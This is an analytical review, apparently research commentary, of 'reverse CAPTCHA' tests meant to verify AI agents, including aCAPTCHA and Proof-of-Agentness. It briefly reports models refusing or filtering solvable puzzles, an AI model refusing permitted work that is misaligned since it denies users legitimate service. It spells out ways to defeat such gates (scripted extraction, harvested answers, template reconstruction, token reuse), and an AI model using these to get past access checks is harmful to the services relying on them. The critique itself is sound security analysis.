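The Clawptcha site advertises pass rates of 99.97% for bots and 0.01% for humans, but no data support them. None of the other projects puts pass rates on its front page. Measuring a rate of 0.01% would take tens of thousands of human attempts, and the site describes no trial. The site is partly a joke, and Clawptcha's *The Manifesto* includes a plan for "world optimization" labeled as satire. The same page makes one sensible suggestion, which is to reject answers that arrive faster than any program could compute them, because the client has probably copied them from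 an earlier session.

### Calculations described in words

Agent Captcha comes closer to a test for agents. Its tasks also end in a hash, but the server describes the operations in ordinary language, so the client must understand the instructions before it can carry them out. Xu and colleagues write that, of the five projects, it comes closest to recognizing that scripts and agents are different.

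The guestbook that shares the name BOTCHA has a very similar design. In the task on its page, the first instruction is to flip every bit in bytes 78 to 98 of a block of data (a byte is eight bits, each a 0 or a 1). Another instruction applies one rule to bytes above a threshold and a different rule to bytes below it. The agent then joins the results and hashes them. Some tasks include decoy instructions that the agent must skip. The agent has 30 seconds to read the instructions, write a program and send the answer.

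Nobody could do these calculations by hand in the time allowed. A weak model could easily misread a range or be misled by a decoy, and a single wrong byte changes the whole hash. The ordinary scripts that pass a hash test would also fail, because they can't interpret the sentences.

Xu and colleagues still reject the design because the operations are fixed once the client has understood them, so a script with a simple language parser would be enough. This is a fair point if the server builds its sentences from a small set of templates. But it is hard to reconcile with their claim that ten lines of code solve every one of these tests, since a parser that handles varied wording and decoys would surely be longer. The guestbook's makers, in turn, overstate what the test can prove. On BOTCHA's front page they promise "actual autonomous agents" and rule out humans who use AI, but they also give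 visitors a prompt to paste into any agent, which is how a human would use AI to sign the guestbook.

### Writing to a numerical condition

A second group of tests combines writing with arithmetic. MoltCaptcha, which *Verdant and Agent Tooling* credits to an AI agent named Korah, requires a short text whose characters' ASCII codes add up to exact totals. ASCII assigns each character a number, and the lowercase letters run from 97 for *a* to 122 for *z*.

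Verdant, a later test on the same model, shows how this works. According to Maples log's *Verdant and Agent Tooling*, the prover has 20 seconds to write a haiku about verification that has exactly 12 words and whose first letters add up to 310. The rule cannot mean the first letters of all 12 words, because even 12 lowercase *a*'s come to 1,164. It must mean the first letters of the three lines, which then need to average a little over 103, the code for *g*. These lines would do:

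> gold seal on the page
> hidden numbers verified
> granted, you may pass

They have 12 words, and *g*, *h* and *g* give 103 + 104 + 103 = 310.

Time is the main obstacle for a person attempting Verdant's challenge. Typing 12 words at an average speed takes 14 seconds, which leaves six seconds to think of a poem. Verdant's developer argues that a person fails because fixing one condition breaks another, but only three letters determine the sum, and the rest of each line can be changed without affecting it. An unaided person would almost always fail if the topic and total were new. If the server repeated them, a person could write the poem in advance.

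How well MoltCaptcha excludes scripts depends on what the server checks. The server can count words and add up codes with a short program, but a script can pass that check by choosing words from a list until the totals fit. To require a real poem about verification, the server would need a language model to judge the text, and the model would add cost and delay and sometimes judge wrongly. Xu and colleagues include MoltCaptcha among the tests that a short script solves, which is right if the server checks only the totals.

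The test is also harder for language models than its makers suggest. Maples log claims that a model solves it "in a single pass" but reports no trials. A strong model can probably work out three suitable letters, but one that makes mistakes with letter codes will fail unless it reasons at length or runs code to check its answer. GPT-6 Astra reasons for so long at its higher settings that it might miss a 20-second limit even though it could easily write the poem.

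ClawHub, a directory of add-ons for agents, published an automated review of MoltCaptcha in May 2026. The review found the add-on safe to install but advised treating a pass as a novelty or an extra signal, and not using it to control access (ClawHub's *MoltCaptcha* (2026)). The add-on suggests that agents challenge one another and publish the results to build a reputation. The review warns against publishing failures automatically, because a wrong label could lead others to distrust a genuine agent.

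### Scrambled text

The third group was designed to be hard for scripts. Browser Use, a company whose software lets agents operate websites, tried such a puzzle for agents that wanted a free API key. In *Prove You Are a Robot*, Secilmis describes the program that generates the puzzles. It picks a type of arithmetic problem, chooses the numbers and spells them out in a random language. It then alternates capital and small letters, inserts random symbols and breaks up the spacing. The agent must answer before the puzzle expires.

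One puzzle that a user received began "a s:tore h?as ^ 二十 pe@rcent off<". With the stray symbols removed and the Chinese numerals translated, it is an ordinary shopping problem. A store takes 20% off items over $50 and 8% off items under $50, and the solver has to find the total cost of a $121 item and a $9 item. The first costs 121 × 0.80 = $96.80 and the second 9 × 0.92 = $8.28, so the answer is $105.08.

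The user posted this puzzle on the technology forum Hacker News in April 2026, after solving it largely by hand. They mistook the character for "one" (一) for a stray dash, and their agent had to point out the error. Another reader remarked that to perhaps 100 million people the puzzle would look like a slightly jumbled math problem. It is hard for a person mostly because it requires knowing the language, which some people do. Secilmis's example uses Toki Pona, an invented language with very few speakers, and would stop nearly everyone. Whether an unaided person passes therefore depends on which language the program chooses and on the time limit, which the company did not publish.

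There is no published pass rate for agents either, only a few reports in the same discussion. Some users' agents solved the puzzle and received a key. One user said that Claude Code refused the task as an apparent violation of its usage policy, and another said that Gemma 4, a small open model from Google, went into an endless loop. Text full of stray symbols may look like an attempt to get past a model's safeguards, so a cautious model could refuse a puzzle it is able to solve.

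Moltbook's puzzles look similar but use plain English and always seem to involve lobsters. moltbook-verify, a software package from Elyan Labs, reproduces one in which a lobster's first claw has a force of "tWeNtY tHrEe NeWtOnS" and its second has a force of five. The lobster "multiplies" its dominance, so the answer is 23 × 5 = 115. Someone who treated this as a physics problem might add the two forces and get 28.

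Elyan Labs observes that this does not stop humans, who can read the scrambled text and solve the sum in seconds, and the example seems to support this. The puzzle does stop small language models, such as the ones with 3 billion parameters (learned numbers that roughly indicate a model's size) that many owners run on their own computers. The odd capitals and symbols break words into unfamiliar text tokens, so the model can no longer recognize the numbers. The puzzle therefore admits people and rejects some genuine agents, which is nearly the opposite of what a reverse CAPTCHA should do.

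Elyan Labs says that Moltbook suspends an agent for days after ten failures. If old failures never expire, an agent that solves 95% of its puzzles will reach ten failures after about 200 posts, and one that solves half will reach ten after about 20. According to Moltbook's instructions for agents, a post may stay hidden until its author solves a puzzle, but trusted agents and administrators are exempt.

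Scrambling makes the puzzles harder for scripts, which cannot simply search the text for digits. But people have published fixed solvers for some of these puzzles, so a pass does not prove that a language model took part. Another scrambled-text test, agentproof, includes a command that runs solvers without a language model against the test to check whether scripts can pass it. None of the other projects appears to offer such a check.

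### The case for a cheap filter

Several makers accept these weaknesses but argue that their tests are still useful. BOTCHA's developers aim only to block "casual human access". They argue that a person who writes a program that uses a language model to pass has built an agent. They say the point of the speed test is to ensure that somebody had to write code.

This is a reasonable aim for a service that wants to discourage casual human visitors. A hash test would at least have forced Reece Rogers, the *Wired* journalist who posed as an agent on Moltbook, to run a program as well. But the test is easy to pass because BOTCHA provides the necessary code. The test for contributing to BOTCHA's own software is even easier. The project accepts code only from AI agents, and checks this by giving contributors five minutes to compute five hashes. A person could run a standard hashing command five times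 and have most of that time left.

Pechnicki built imrobot for a different reason. In *Why I Built a Reverse-CAPTCHA That Verifies AI Agents, Not Humans*, he explains that scrapers, which are programs that copy data from websites in bulk, were using his service while posing as agents. He argues that API keys did not help because they establish who a client is, not what it can do. A test that needs no registration is convenient, but it is an odd defense against scrapers. Since scrapers are scripts and imrobot lets scripts through, it would stop only those whose owners had not added the solver.

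Browser Use had the clearest case for its puzzle, because people could already get the free service through the ordinary sign-up page, so it did no harm if some of them solved it. In the Hacker News discussion *Prove you are a robot*, lukasec explained on the company's behalf that the puzzle was meant to let agents sign up without human help while stopping scripts from collecting free API keys in bulk. lukasec added that ordinary CAPTCHAs don't reliably keep bots out either, since the company's own agents regularly solve them.

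Mass registration is a problem for services like these. Gal Nagli of Wiz told Fortune that he could register a million agents on Moltbook in minutes. A puzzle that needs a language model makes each registration require some computation. A colleague of lukasec's compared it to making the client prove that it had used some computing power, and argued that the amount is small enough that honest users would hardly notice it.

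The cost is just as small for everyone else. Another reader asked what would prevent someone from calling a language model a thousand times, and nobody from the company replied. At OpenAI's input price, a puzzle of 300 text tokens costs about a third of a cent to read, so a thousand keys would cost around three dollars plus whatever the model spends on reasoning. That would deter someone who wanted keys for fun, but not someone who could resell them or use that much free service.

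Limiting registrations deals with the same problem more directly. In addition to using HATCHA, monday.com limits each internet address to 15 account-creation requests per minute. This still allows 21,600 requests a day from one address, but the limit applies equally to people, scripts and agents, and it doesn't reject an agent for failing a puzzle.

By August 2026, Browser Use had retired its test. According to the notice at the top of Secilmis's article, users can instead create an API key and give it to their agent, and agents with a cryptocurrency wallet can pay through a payment protocol. The notice includes no reason for the change. The company may have found that too many agents failed or that too many scripts passed, but it has published no figures on either. It may also have decided that the puzzle wasn't worth maintaining, since owners can create a key in a minute and have little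 need for their agent to earn one.

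## Timed reading tests: aCAPTCHA and Proof-of-Agentness

Scripts pass most of the tests in use because a programmer can work out the steps in advance. Reading tests are harder to script because a program without a language model has no general way to answer questions about a page of unfamiliar prose. They also slow people down, since a person needs minutes to read a page. Two research designs from 2026 use reading tests. aCAPTCHA is meant to keep out both people and scripts, while Proof-of-Agentness, a later design by two of the same researchers, is meant to keep out only scripts.

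### Questions that machines answer better than people

The idea of telling people from language models by what each does badly is a few years older. *Bot or Human?* (Wang, Luo and colleagues, 2023) proposed FLAIR, a method for detecting a chatbot with a single question. Some of the questions, such as how often one letter appears in a jumble of letters, were easy for people and hard for the models of the time. GPT-4 could already solve many of these by writing code, though *Perceptual Gaps* (Chong, 2026) found that much newer models still could not read text drawn in ASCII art.

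The other questions were easy for models and hard for people, as a reverse CAPTCHA requires. Memory questions asked for every item in a long category, such as the capitals of all the US states, or for an obscure fact, such as the weight of the world's heaviest lemon. Calculation questions asked for the product of two four-digit numbers. Ten volunteers, given 10 seconds per question, got 6% of the memory questions and 2% of the calculations right. The six language models in the comparison got at least 93% of each type right.

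The calculation result probably understates people's ability. Wang and colleagues accepted any product within 10% of the true one, to allow for models that guess well without calculating exactly. A person who knew this could often have passed by rounding. For example, rounding 4,812 × 6,937 to 5,000 × 7,000 gives 35 million, which is less than 5% above the true product of 33,380,844.

These questions are a poor way to catch bots, since a bot can pretend not to know the answer. They also have two problems when used to admit machines. The 10-second limit kept the volunteers from using a calculator or a search engine, so the questions were hard for people only under that limit. A script can also multiply, or look up a capital in a stored list, faster than any language model.

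### Why aCAPTCHA uses reading

Xu and colleagues looked for a task that scripts would also fail, and set three conditions for it. The verifier must be able to estimate the minimum time a person needs. The task must require reasoning, so that fixed rules are not enough. Software must be able to produce new examples without an expert writing each one.

Under these conditions, a general-knowledge quiz is unsuitable because the time it takes depends on what the person knows. Difficult mathematics has a similar problem, since a gifted person may be far quicker than average. Hashes and prime numbers are unsuitable because they need no reasoning, and so are logic puzzles, because somebody has to write good ones by hand. Reading meets all three conditions, in their view, because psychologists have measured reading speeds for over a century, a language model can write passages in bulk, and no fixed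 program understands new prose in general.

The last claim is true, but it is broader than the test needs. To pass, a script only has to handle the kinds of questions and passages that one server sends, not understand prose in general. Whether it can do that depends on how well those questions and passages are written. Xu and colleagues call reading a promising candidate, but acknowledge that the exact boundary between what scripts and language models can do is an open research question.

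### Three linked rounds

aCAPTCHA is supposed to test all three of the capabilities that define an agent in Xu and colleagues' scheme: action, reasoning and persistent state, or memory. No test could cover every form of these, so aCAPTCHA reduces each to one narrow task. Acting means sending web requests, reasoning means answering a question about a passage, and remembering means using what came up in earlier rounds. A session goes as follows:

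1. The first passage stands alone, so answering its question tests only action and reasoning.
2. The second passage refers to the first only indirectly, for example as "the enzyme previously identified as anomalous", and may overturn what the first one suggested. The prover now needs to remember the first round.
3. The third passage depends on both earlier rounds in the same way.

Each round builds on the previous answer, so a prover cannot give the three rounds to three helpers to work on at the same time.

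The measures that should stop people from searching the passages are also meant to stop scripts. For example, the printed report on five enzymes never labels one as confirmed or ruled out. It says instead that one enzyme's readings were high in only one run, another's drifted briefly and then corrected themselves, a third's returned to normal when three laboratories repeated the work, and a fourth's came from a sample preparation fault. That leaves PFK1 as the only enzyme whose unusual reading held up. The report also includes an early automated notice that wrongly blamed a different enzyme, TYR_K3.

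The trap is fairly weak, because the next sentence withdraws the notice. A script might not even need to avoid the trap, because the sentence about PFK1 repeats so much of the question that the script could probably find it by counting shared words.

A script could also save old answers. The trial used passages from five fields: biochemistry, cybersecurity, clinical trials, food safety and financial markets. Each field had four sets of three linked passages, and each passage had three possible questions. Choosing a field, a set and one question per passage gives 5 × 4 × 3³ = 540 possible sessions. Xu and colleagues argue that with enough combinations, storing answers becomes infeasible because an attacker cannot predict which combination will come up.

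But the server shows each question before it expects an answer, so the attacker doesn't have to predict anything. Security depends on the number of separate questions, and there are only 5 × 4 × 3 × 3 = 180. Suppose an attacker has an agent take the test repeatedly and saves the questions and answers from 100 successful sessions. If the server chooses questions at random, a script that only looks up saved answers will then pass about 59% of new sessions. Xu and colleagues recommend retiring exposed passages. A real service would need a much larger stock and would have to keep replacing it.

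The tests of action and memory add little. The action test is meant to exclude programs that only forward text to a language model and so cannot act, but it always requires the same few web requests, which a programmer can write in advance. The program can handle the memory test by sending the earlier passages to the model again with each new question. Xu and colleagues accept that a forwarding program with these additions would pass, and they count it as an agent. aCAPTCHA therefore relies almost entirely on its reading questions to keep scripts out.

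### A theorem that repeats its assumption

Xu and colleagues also present aCAPTCHA as a security game, a standard way in cryptography to state exactly what an attacker must not be able to do. The verifier draws a new challenge, sends it to the prover, and accepts if the correct answer arrives within the time limit τ. The test is secure if every prover that lacks at least one of the three capabilities has at most a small probability ε of winning.

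Their soundness theorem starts from an assumption about such provers:

- **Assumption:** a prover that lacks a capability solves a challenge within τ with a probability of at most ε.
- **Theorem:** if the assumption holds, a prover that lacks a capability wins the game with a probability of at most ε.

Winning the game means solving a challenge within τ, so these are the same statement. The proof adds an intermediary that receives a challenge, passes it to the prover, and returns the prover's answer. The proof concludes that the prover can't succeed more often than the assumption allows. The reasoning is valid, but it gives no reason to believe the assumption.

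For people, the assumption is nearly true by definition, because the scheme doesn't count a capability that someone uses too slowly. The evidence that people are in fact too slow comes from reading speeds, not from the theorem. For scripts, the assumption is a substantial claim about what programs can do without general reasoning. Xu and colleagues treat scripts as excluded by the design and tried none against the passages.

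The proof for an ordinary CAPTCHA establishes more. Von Ahn and colleagues tied passing the test to solving a hard AI problem that can be stated separately from it, such as identifying an image after a random distortion. Researchers can work on that problem without seeing the CAPTCHA, and if they fail for years, their failure is evidence that the test is secure, until someone solves the problem and shows that it isn't. An equivalent proof for aCAPTCHA would need a separately stated reading problem that experts agree no script can solve.

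Xu and colleagues' second theorem, on completeness, has a similar weakness. The theorem is that an agent with all three capabilities passes with probability at least 1 − δ, where δ covers failures from difficult questions and delays. Since δ can be any size, the theorem is compatible with any pass rate. In their trial, at most 13 of 20 sessions succeeded, which puts δ at 0.35 or more.

### Proof-of-Agentness: looking for a language model

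In October 2026, two of the aCAPTCHA researchers published *Proof-of-Agentness* (Xu and Li, 2026), which has a different target: whether a language model takes part in an interaction. By their definition, a model takes part if the client uses the model's output to interpret information, choose an action or produce a response. They describe two sources of evidence, a reading challenge and an analysis of how visitors browse a site.

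They want this evidence for an economic reason. An ordinary CAPTCHA discourages people from flooding a site with junk because each request takes a little human attention. On a service for agents, the corresponding resource is inference, the computation a model performs to read and write. A script can send junk almost for free because it doesn't run a model, while the agents that receive the junk have to pay for the inference to read it. If every visitor had to use a model to get in, flooding the service would cost money.

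The challenge does nothing to exclude people, who are hardly relevant to its purpose. It has no time limit to keep them out, and Xu and Li did not test it on human participants. The reports in their trial had a median length of about 820 words, which an average adult could read in three and a half minutes.

### From a hidden table to a question

aCAPTCHA's passages are finished texts with stored answers. Proof-of-Agentness instead assembles a new report for every challenge, in four steps:

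1. Before the service opens, a language model writes a library of report templates with blanks for names and values. It also writes questions, each paired with a small function that computes the answer, and lists of names and values to fill the blanks.
2. For each challenge, the server draws a new random number, the seed, which it keeps private. The seed determines the template and the facts that fill it, and the server stores these facts in a hidden table.
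3. The server inserts the facts into the report and the question and sends both to the prover. It runs the question's function on the hidden table to get the correct answer.
4. The prover replies, and the server compares the reply with a list of accepted answers, ignoring differences in capital letters and spacing.

In the example that Xu and Li print, the question is which of two receptors, GABA-A or CXCR4, had the higher IC50. This is the concentration of a substance needed to halve the activity being measured. The report is 624 words long and gives four properties for each of six molecules. The values in it can be put back into a table:

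| Molecule | Type | IC50 (µM) | Hill slope | Variation between repeats | Binding mode |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GABA-A | Receptor | 0.14 | 1.58 | 9.4% | Competitive |
| CXCR4 | Receptor | 8.35 | 0.74 | 25.5% | Inverse agonist |
| LDH-γ | Enzyme | 0.72 | 0.96 | 5.6% | Noncompetitive |
| PFK-1 | Enzyme | 64.5 | 0.62 | 1.4% | Uncompetitive |
| Erlotinib | Compound | 0.31 | 1.03 | 16.3% | Covalent reversible |
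| Metformin | Compound | 4.90 | 1.76 | 12.8% | Partial agonist |

The server gets the answer, CXCR4, just by comparing 0.14 with 8.35, but the prover first has to find those numbers in the report's prose. The report spreads each molecule's properties over several paragraphs, among irrelevant figures such as temperature and salt concentration. Like the aCAPTCHA passage, it includes an early conclusion that turns out to be wrong, in this case that the two receptors behaved almost identically.

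This method takes the answer from the same table as the report, so the two should agree if the template is sound. The server needs no model while it is running. Building a challenge and checking the reply took about a third of a millisecond on an Apple M5 computer, or roughly 3,000 challenges per second if the computer did nothing else. Saved answers are much less useful than with aCAPTCHA, because the next report from the same template will contain different molecules and numbers.

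The example is still easy to script. The two values appear in consecutive, almost identical sentences that each give the receptor's name, its variation between repeats and its IC50. A program could find the sentence containing both a receptor's name and "IC50", take the number after "IC50", and do the same for the other receptor. It would get 0.14 and 8.35 without understanding anything about receptors. Values in other templates may be harder to extract, but writing this rule required no special knowledge of the library.

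### What the trial found

Xu and Li gave the same 100 questions to eight language models. Sixty questions asked for a value, 20 asked which of two named items had more or less of some property, and 20 asked for the highest or lowest item of a certain type. The models answered 772 of 800 correctly, or 96.5%. DeepSeek-V4.1-Flash and Qwen3.8-Flash got everything right, and MiniMax-M3.1-Flash did worst with 85. Claude Haiku 5.5 missed four questions, two of them because its safety filter blocked questions about food safety.

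The median response time ranged from 1.4 to 6.1 seconds, depending on the model. Each challenge used an average of 1,647 text tokens, more than 90% of them for reading the report and instructions.

This pass rate is much higher than aCAPTCHA's. Even if a model had to answer three questions in a row, a 96.5% success rate on each would let it pass about 90% of the time. But the comparison is somewhat biased in Proof-of-Agentness's favor, because the aCAPTCHA trial used a complete agent that had to navigate the exchange, while here the researchers' software sent each report straight to a model and collected the reply. The Proof-of-Agentness trial therefore shows that models can answer the questions, but not how often agents would complete the test on a real website.

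Most of the models were also fast and lightweight. A considerable benefit of having no time limit here is that stronger models can reason for a minute or more before answering, which would be a problem under aCAPTCHA's time limit.

The evidence about scripts is weaker. Xu and Li wrote two scripts. Nearest Text, which looks for keywords from the question and picks an answer close to them, got 21 questions right. Shallow Relation, which uses fixed patterns to extract names, properties and values, got only 4. A script that guessed at random on the 20 questions with two options and left the other 80 blank would be expected to get 10.

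Shallow Relation's result therefore shows mainly that its patterns did not fit the reports. The trial included no stronger script, so it did not measure how well a determined programmer could do after studying a few dozen challenges. Even the crude keyword method succeeded a fifth of the time, so a script written for the purpose might do much better.

Xu and Li suggest that a server could screen out weak questions, for example by discarding those that simple scripts solve. This would help against scripts that the server's owner already has, but not necessarily against an attacker's. Another remedy, which von Ahn and colleagues proposed for ordinary CAPTCHAs, is to repeat the test. Requiring three correct answers in a row would reduce Nearest Text's success rate from 21% to just under 1%, if its failures are independent. But MiniMax-M3.1-Flash would then pass only 61% of the time, and a script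 that solves 90% of questions would pass 73% of the time.

Xu and Li's proposed scoring system combines the evidence about a client into an AgentScore from 0 to 100, which measures confidence that the client is an agent. Passing one challenge earns the full 100. Without screening or repetition, a simple keyword script would therefore get the highest score on one visit in five.

### The secret library

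An attacker who had the template library could write a simple script to match each report to its template, read the values out of the blanks and calculate the answer. Xu and Li therefore require the verifier to keep the library private.

von Ahn and colleagues did not allow this kind of secrecy in a CAPTCHA. They imagined a test whose owner has a large secret book and asks whether a given paragraph makes sense, with some paragraphs taken from the book and others generated by a program. The test might well work until somebody got hold of the book. After that, a program could pass without any advance in AI, so they ruled that a CAPTCHA must remain secure even when its code and data are public. It may hide only the random choices it makes for each test. The seed in Proof-of-Agentness meets this standard, and the library does not.

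The library is also difficult to keep secret because every challenge reveals part of it. The one in the trial had 40 templates, 291 questions and 208 names. If the server picks templates at random, an attacker will need about 170 requests on average to see all 40, without having to answer any. A language model could then compare the reports and write the script. The attacker would pay for inference only once, because the script would pass later challenges without it. Xu and Li advise replacing the library from time to time, which works only if the owner replaces it faster than attackers can reconstruct it.

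A verifier could avoid needing a library by writing a new passage for each test. Xu and colleagues outlined this approach for aCAPTCHA, as a way for two agents to test each other. Each agent follows public instructions to write a passage and question, then asks a model to answer the question without seeing the expected answer. If the two answers differ, the agent discards the question as ambiguous. The instructions can be public because nobody has seen the passage before. However, the verifier must pay for a model to write and check several hundred words, while the prover only has to read them and reply in a few words. Attackers could therefore cheaply run up a service's bill by flooding it with requests.

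### What the change of target concedes

The two tests disagree about who should pass, even when both work exactly as intended:

| Who answers | aCAPTCHA | Proof-of-Agentness |
|---|---|---|
| A person who reads the passage unaided | Should fail, by being too slow | Can pass, given enough time |
| A script with no language model | Should fail | Should fail |
| A program that only forwards text to a model | Should fail, until someone adds the missing requests | Should pass |
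| An agent | Should pass | Should pass |

The third row shows how much the meaning of "agent" has changed. The eight models in the Proof-of-Agentness trial answered through software that forwarded the questions to them and collected the replies. These clients would be closer to scripts than to agents under aCAPTCHA's definitions, but they count as agents under the new one. Since they count because a model produced the answers, "proof of model participation" would be a more accurate name for the test.

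Xu and Li do not discuss aCAPTCHA or explain why they no longer try to exclude people. The new aim is easier to defend because it needs no assumptions about how fast people read and doesn't require the verifier to set a time limit that slow agents might miss. It is also more modest. A person who copies the report into a chatbot and returns the answer satisfies the definition, so the test has not failed by letting them in.

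Even this weaker guarantee applies only at the moment of the test. Xu and Li point out that a client can use a model to pass and then switch to a script, which spreads the tokens used on the test over everything the script does. If one pass allows 1,000 posts, the 1,647 text tokens average fewer than two per post, far too few to deter a spammer. Testing more often increases token use by the same amount for spammers and honest agents.

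## Why passing a test does not rule out a human directing the agent

Once a model has passed a test, a person can take over as easily as a script can. An owner can also control an agent without taking over. The agent can answer the test and do all the posting afterward, while the owner decides what it posts.

### Two agents with the same answers

Suppose two people run identical copies of an agent. One lets it decide what to post on a forum, and the other plans to dictate every post. Before either copy can post, the forum gives it 15 seconds to read a passage and answer a question. Both copies answer without their owners' help. The forum receives an answer and a response time from each, and neither depends on the owners' plans, because the same program did the same work.

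A verifier can judge only what it receives. If independent and directed agents give the same answers at the same speeds, any rule that accepts 95% of the independent ones will also accept 95% of the directed ones. A harder question or a shorter time limit may lower that figure, but by the same amount for both. Better test design could fix a puzzle that scripts can solve or a passage that people can search, but it could not fix this problem.

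The owner's instructions might add a slight delay if the agent reads them along with the passage. But a model reads even long instructions in a fraction of a second, and the agent could take the test in a fresh session that doesn't include them. Xu and Li acknowledge that a service can generally observe what a client does but not the computation behind it. Even observing all the computation during the test might not reveal that a human is directing the agent, since the owner may not have decided yet what to dictate.

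### A worked example

A verifier can use Bayes' rule to calculate the probability that a visitor who passed is of a particular kind. This is that kind's share of all visitors multiplied by its pass rate, divided by the sum of those products for all kinds. The shares and pass rates below are invented for illustration.

| Visitor | Share of all visitors | Pass rate | Share × pass rate | Share of those who pass |
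|---|---|---|---|---|
| Independent agent | 50% | 95% | 0.4750 | 55.5% |
| Directed agent | 40% | 95% | 0.3800 | 44.4% |
| Unaided human | 10% | 0.1% | 0.0001 | 0.01% |

The test excludes nearly all unaided humans, reducing them from one in ten visitors to about one in 8,550 of those who pass. But it doesn't change the ratio of independent agents to directed ones, which stays at five to four. Directed agents rise from 40% of visitors to 44.4% of those who pass, because almost all the unaided humans have been removed.

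Repeating the test doesn't help the verifier tell a directed agent from an independent one. Three passes in a row are good evidence against a script that guesses, because such a script passes less often than an agent. But directed and independent agents pass equally often, so the ratio stays at five independent agents to four directed ones however many times they pass. For the verifier to be 95% sure after one pass that a visitor was independent, directed agents would have to pass only about 6% of the time while independent ones still passed 95% of the time.

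The probability that a human is directing an agent that passes therefore depends almost entirely on what proportion of the agents taking the test are directed. If nine in ten are directed, about nine in ten of those that pass will be too, so a verifier who didn't know the proportion beforehand won't learn it from the test.

Failing the test may also be weak evidence of who is responding. With the figures above, 69% of those who fail are unaided humans. But if agents passed only 65% of the time, the highest rate aCAPTCHA's trial allows, about three quarters of those who fail would be agents.

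### How a human stays in charge

A person has four main ways to use an agent to pass a test and still keep control, which differ mostly in when the person acts.

The simplest way for a person to pass is to relay the challenge to a model and return the model's answer as their own. The person takes part in the forum by hand and uses the model only for the tests. This person is not really directing an agent, but the verifier receives the same thing as it would from a directed agent. Xu and Li compare an attacker's use of a model with paid services in which people solve ordinary CAPTCHAs for bots. With a reverse CAPTCHA the roles are switched, and the model's answers cost very little.

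A person can also let an agent pass the test and then use the access token themselves. Humanproof's test takes at most three seconds, but its token lasts 24 hours, so the agent's owner could type every message for the rest of the day. Xu and colleagues acknowledge that a pass does not establish a persistent identity, so it can't show that whoever uses the service later is the party that took the test.

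Xu and Li recommend tying each permission to one client and to particular operations, with an expiry time and a limit on reuse. These are sensible precautions against token theft, but the agent's owner doesn't need to steal the token. An owner who types on the agent's own computer stays within all of these limits.

Owners can also direct an agent before the test begins, by giving it standing instructions or finished text. *MIT Technology Review*, in the article reproduced by Schneier on Security, described even the posts that bots wrote on Moltbook as "more puppetry than autonomy", because people had supplied the prompts that governed the bots' behavior. WBUR (2026) reported that some people registered many bots there, sometimes hundreds or thousands, which let them prompt the bots to talk to one another and make a topic or opinion more visible. Each of those bots could have passed a reading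 test without human help while still following its owner's prompts.

In the more extreme case, a human gives the agent finished text to post. One of the posts that Karpathy shared called for private spaces where humans could not see what the bots were saying. *MIT Technology Review* later found that a person pretending to be a bot had written it, according to Business Today (2026). A reverse CAPTCHA might have stopped that person from posting by hand, but not from giving the same words to an agent that could pass the test.

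Finally, a person might make only a few important decisions. The agent could do the research and write the drafts, then ask its owner before it buys or publishes anything. People directed AI agents in roughly this way in a 2025 espionage campaign. The agent works alone between decisions and can take any number of tests without involving its owner.

### aCAPTCHA's reply

Xu and colleagues considered a human with a model when they listed the attackers that aCAPTCHA might face:

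1. A human alone, who is too slow.
2. A human with a language model as an assistant.
3. A script that forwards text to a model but cannot act on the reply.
4. Anyone or anything that shows all three capabilities within the time limit. This includes a hostile agent, a forwarding script with the missing parts added, and a human whose tools are good enough.

The reply to the second attacker is that a human who takes part in any link of the chain makes it too slow to meet the time limit. If the human takes no part, the model has handled the whole challenge by itself, which "by definition makes it an agent".

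A human who has to read the passage can't finish within the time limit. At 300 words per minute, which Xu and colleagues give as the ceiling for full comprehension, the shortest passage in their trial takes about 53 seconds to read, and the limit is 15 seconds. But this doesn't show that every human contribution is too slow.

Someone who adds only a few words needs very little time. The agent in the trial had a median response time of 7.1 seconds, which leaves 7.9 of the 15 seconds allowed. At the typing speed Xu and colleagues assume, 0.9 text tokens per second, a person could type about seven tokens, or five words, in that time. An instruction of that length, such as "Vote against the new rule", might determine everything the agent writes for the next hour. In half of the rounds the agent took longer than 7.1 seconds, which would have left the person less time after it finished, but they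 could type while the agent was reading and so have nearly the full 15 seconds.

The owner's added words would not be part of the answer, which has to match one stored on the server. They would concern what the agent does next, and the owner could just as well type them a minute before or after the test. The time limit restricts the owner only during the few seconds when they have the least reason to interfere.

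A person may even be able to relay the challenge by hand within the time limit, because copying a passage is much quicker than reading it. The models in the Proof-of-Agentness trial had median response times of 1.4 to 6.1 seconds, on reports longer than aCAPTCHA's average passage. That would leave a person roughly 9 to 13 seconds to paste the passage into a chatbot and copy the short answer back. A practiced person could probably do this, though perhaps not in all three rounds. A small program that did the copying would remove the difficulty.

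The second part of the reply is true, but only because of how Xu and colleagues define an agent. Their stated aim is to verify that the other party is a genuine agent "rather than a human pretending to be one". When someone dictates posts through an agent, the other party includes both a genuine agent and a human pretending to be one. The definition determines whether the software that answered the test counts as an agent, not who chose the posts.

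Xu and colleagues come close to conceding this in the fourth item on their list, which includes a human who uses external tools to show all three capabilities in time. They say that this class "cannot be excluded by construction". Yet they count the human with an assistant, in the second item, among those the test excludes, and the two cases differ only in whether the assistant works well enough.

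They also say that a service can choose between stricter settings, which let in fewer of the wrong visitors, and looser ones, which turn away fewer genuine agents. This tradeoff applies to unaided humans and scripts but not to directed agents, because stricter settings would turn away directed and independent agents at the same rate. Their soundness theorem does not cover directed agents either, because it limits the success of provers that lack at least one of the three capabilities, and a directed agent has them all.

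Wiz listed "validation of agent autonomy" among the things Moltbook lacked in its first days. A test like aCAPTCHA would have checked that something other than a person or a simple script was answering, but not that the agent was acting autonomously.

### Testing during the conversation

If an agent is tested only at the start of a session, its owner can intervene freely afterward. A natural improvement is to test more often and make the tests depend on the conversation. Moltbook already tests often, but its arithmetic puzzles are unrelated to the posts, so a person can write a post and have an agent solve the puzzle.

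A stricter forum could time the posts themselves by showing an agent a new message and accepting a reply only if it arrives within 15 seconds and addresses the message. A person who types 52 words per minute, the average in the large typing study by Dhakal and colleagues, can write 13 words in that time if they read nothing first. A 100-word reply would take them nearly two minutes. If the forum applied this rule to every reply, a model would have to write nearly all of the text, and a person with an access token could no longer type the messages themselves.

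A time limit on a forum would work only for replies, because the clock has to start when the person first sees something new, such as another user's message. Someone writing a new post chooses when to submit it and could have spent all afternoon on it. The forum could ask for a quick follow-up, such as a summary or an answer to an objection, but an agent can write these even if its owner wrote the post.

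Even for replies, the time limit restricts how much a person can write far more than how much they can decide. Xu and colleagues cite reaction-time research in which a simple choice takes about 0.35 seconds, plus 0.15 seconds for each doubling of the number of options. Choosing one of four familiar options would therefore take about 0.65 seconds. If an agent showed its owner four short labels, such as "agree", "object", "joke" and "ignore", the owner could decide what the reply said by pressing a key and leave the agent more than ten seconds to write it. The owner would need another second or two to understand the message, or the agent could summarize it in a few words.

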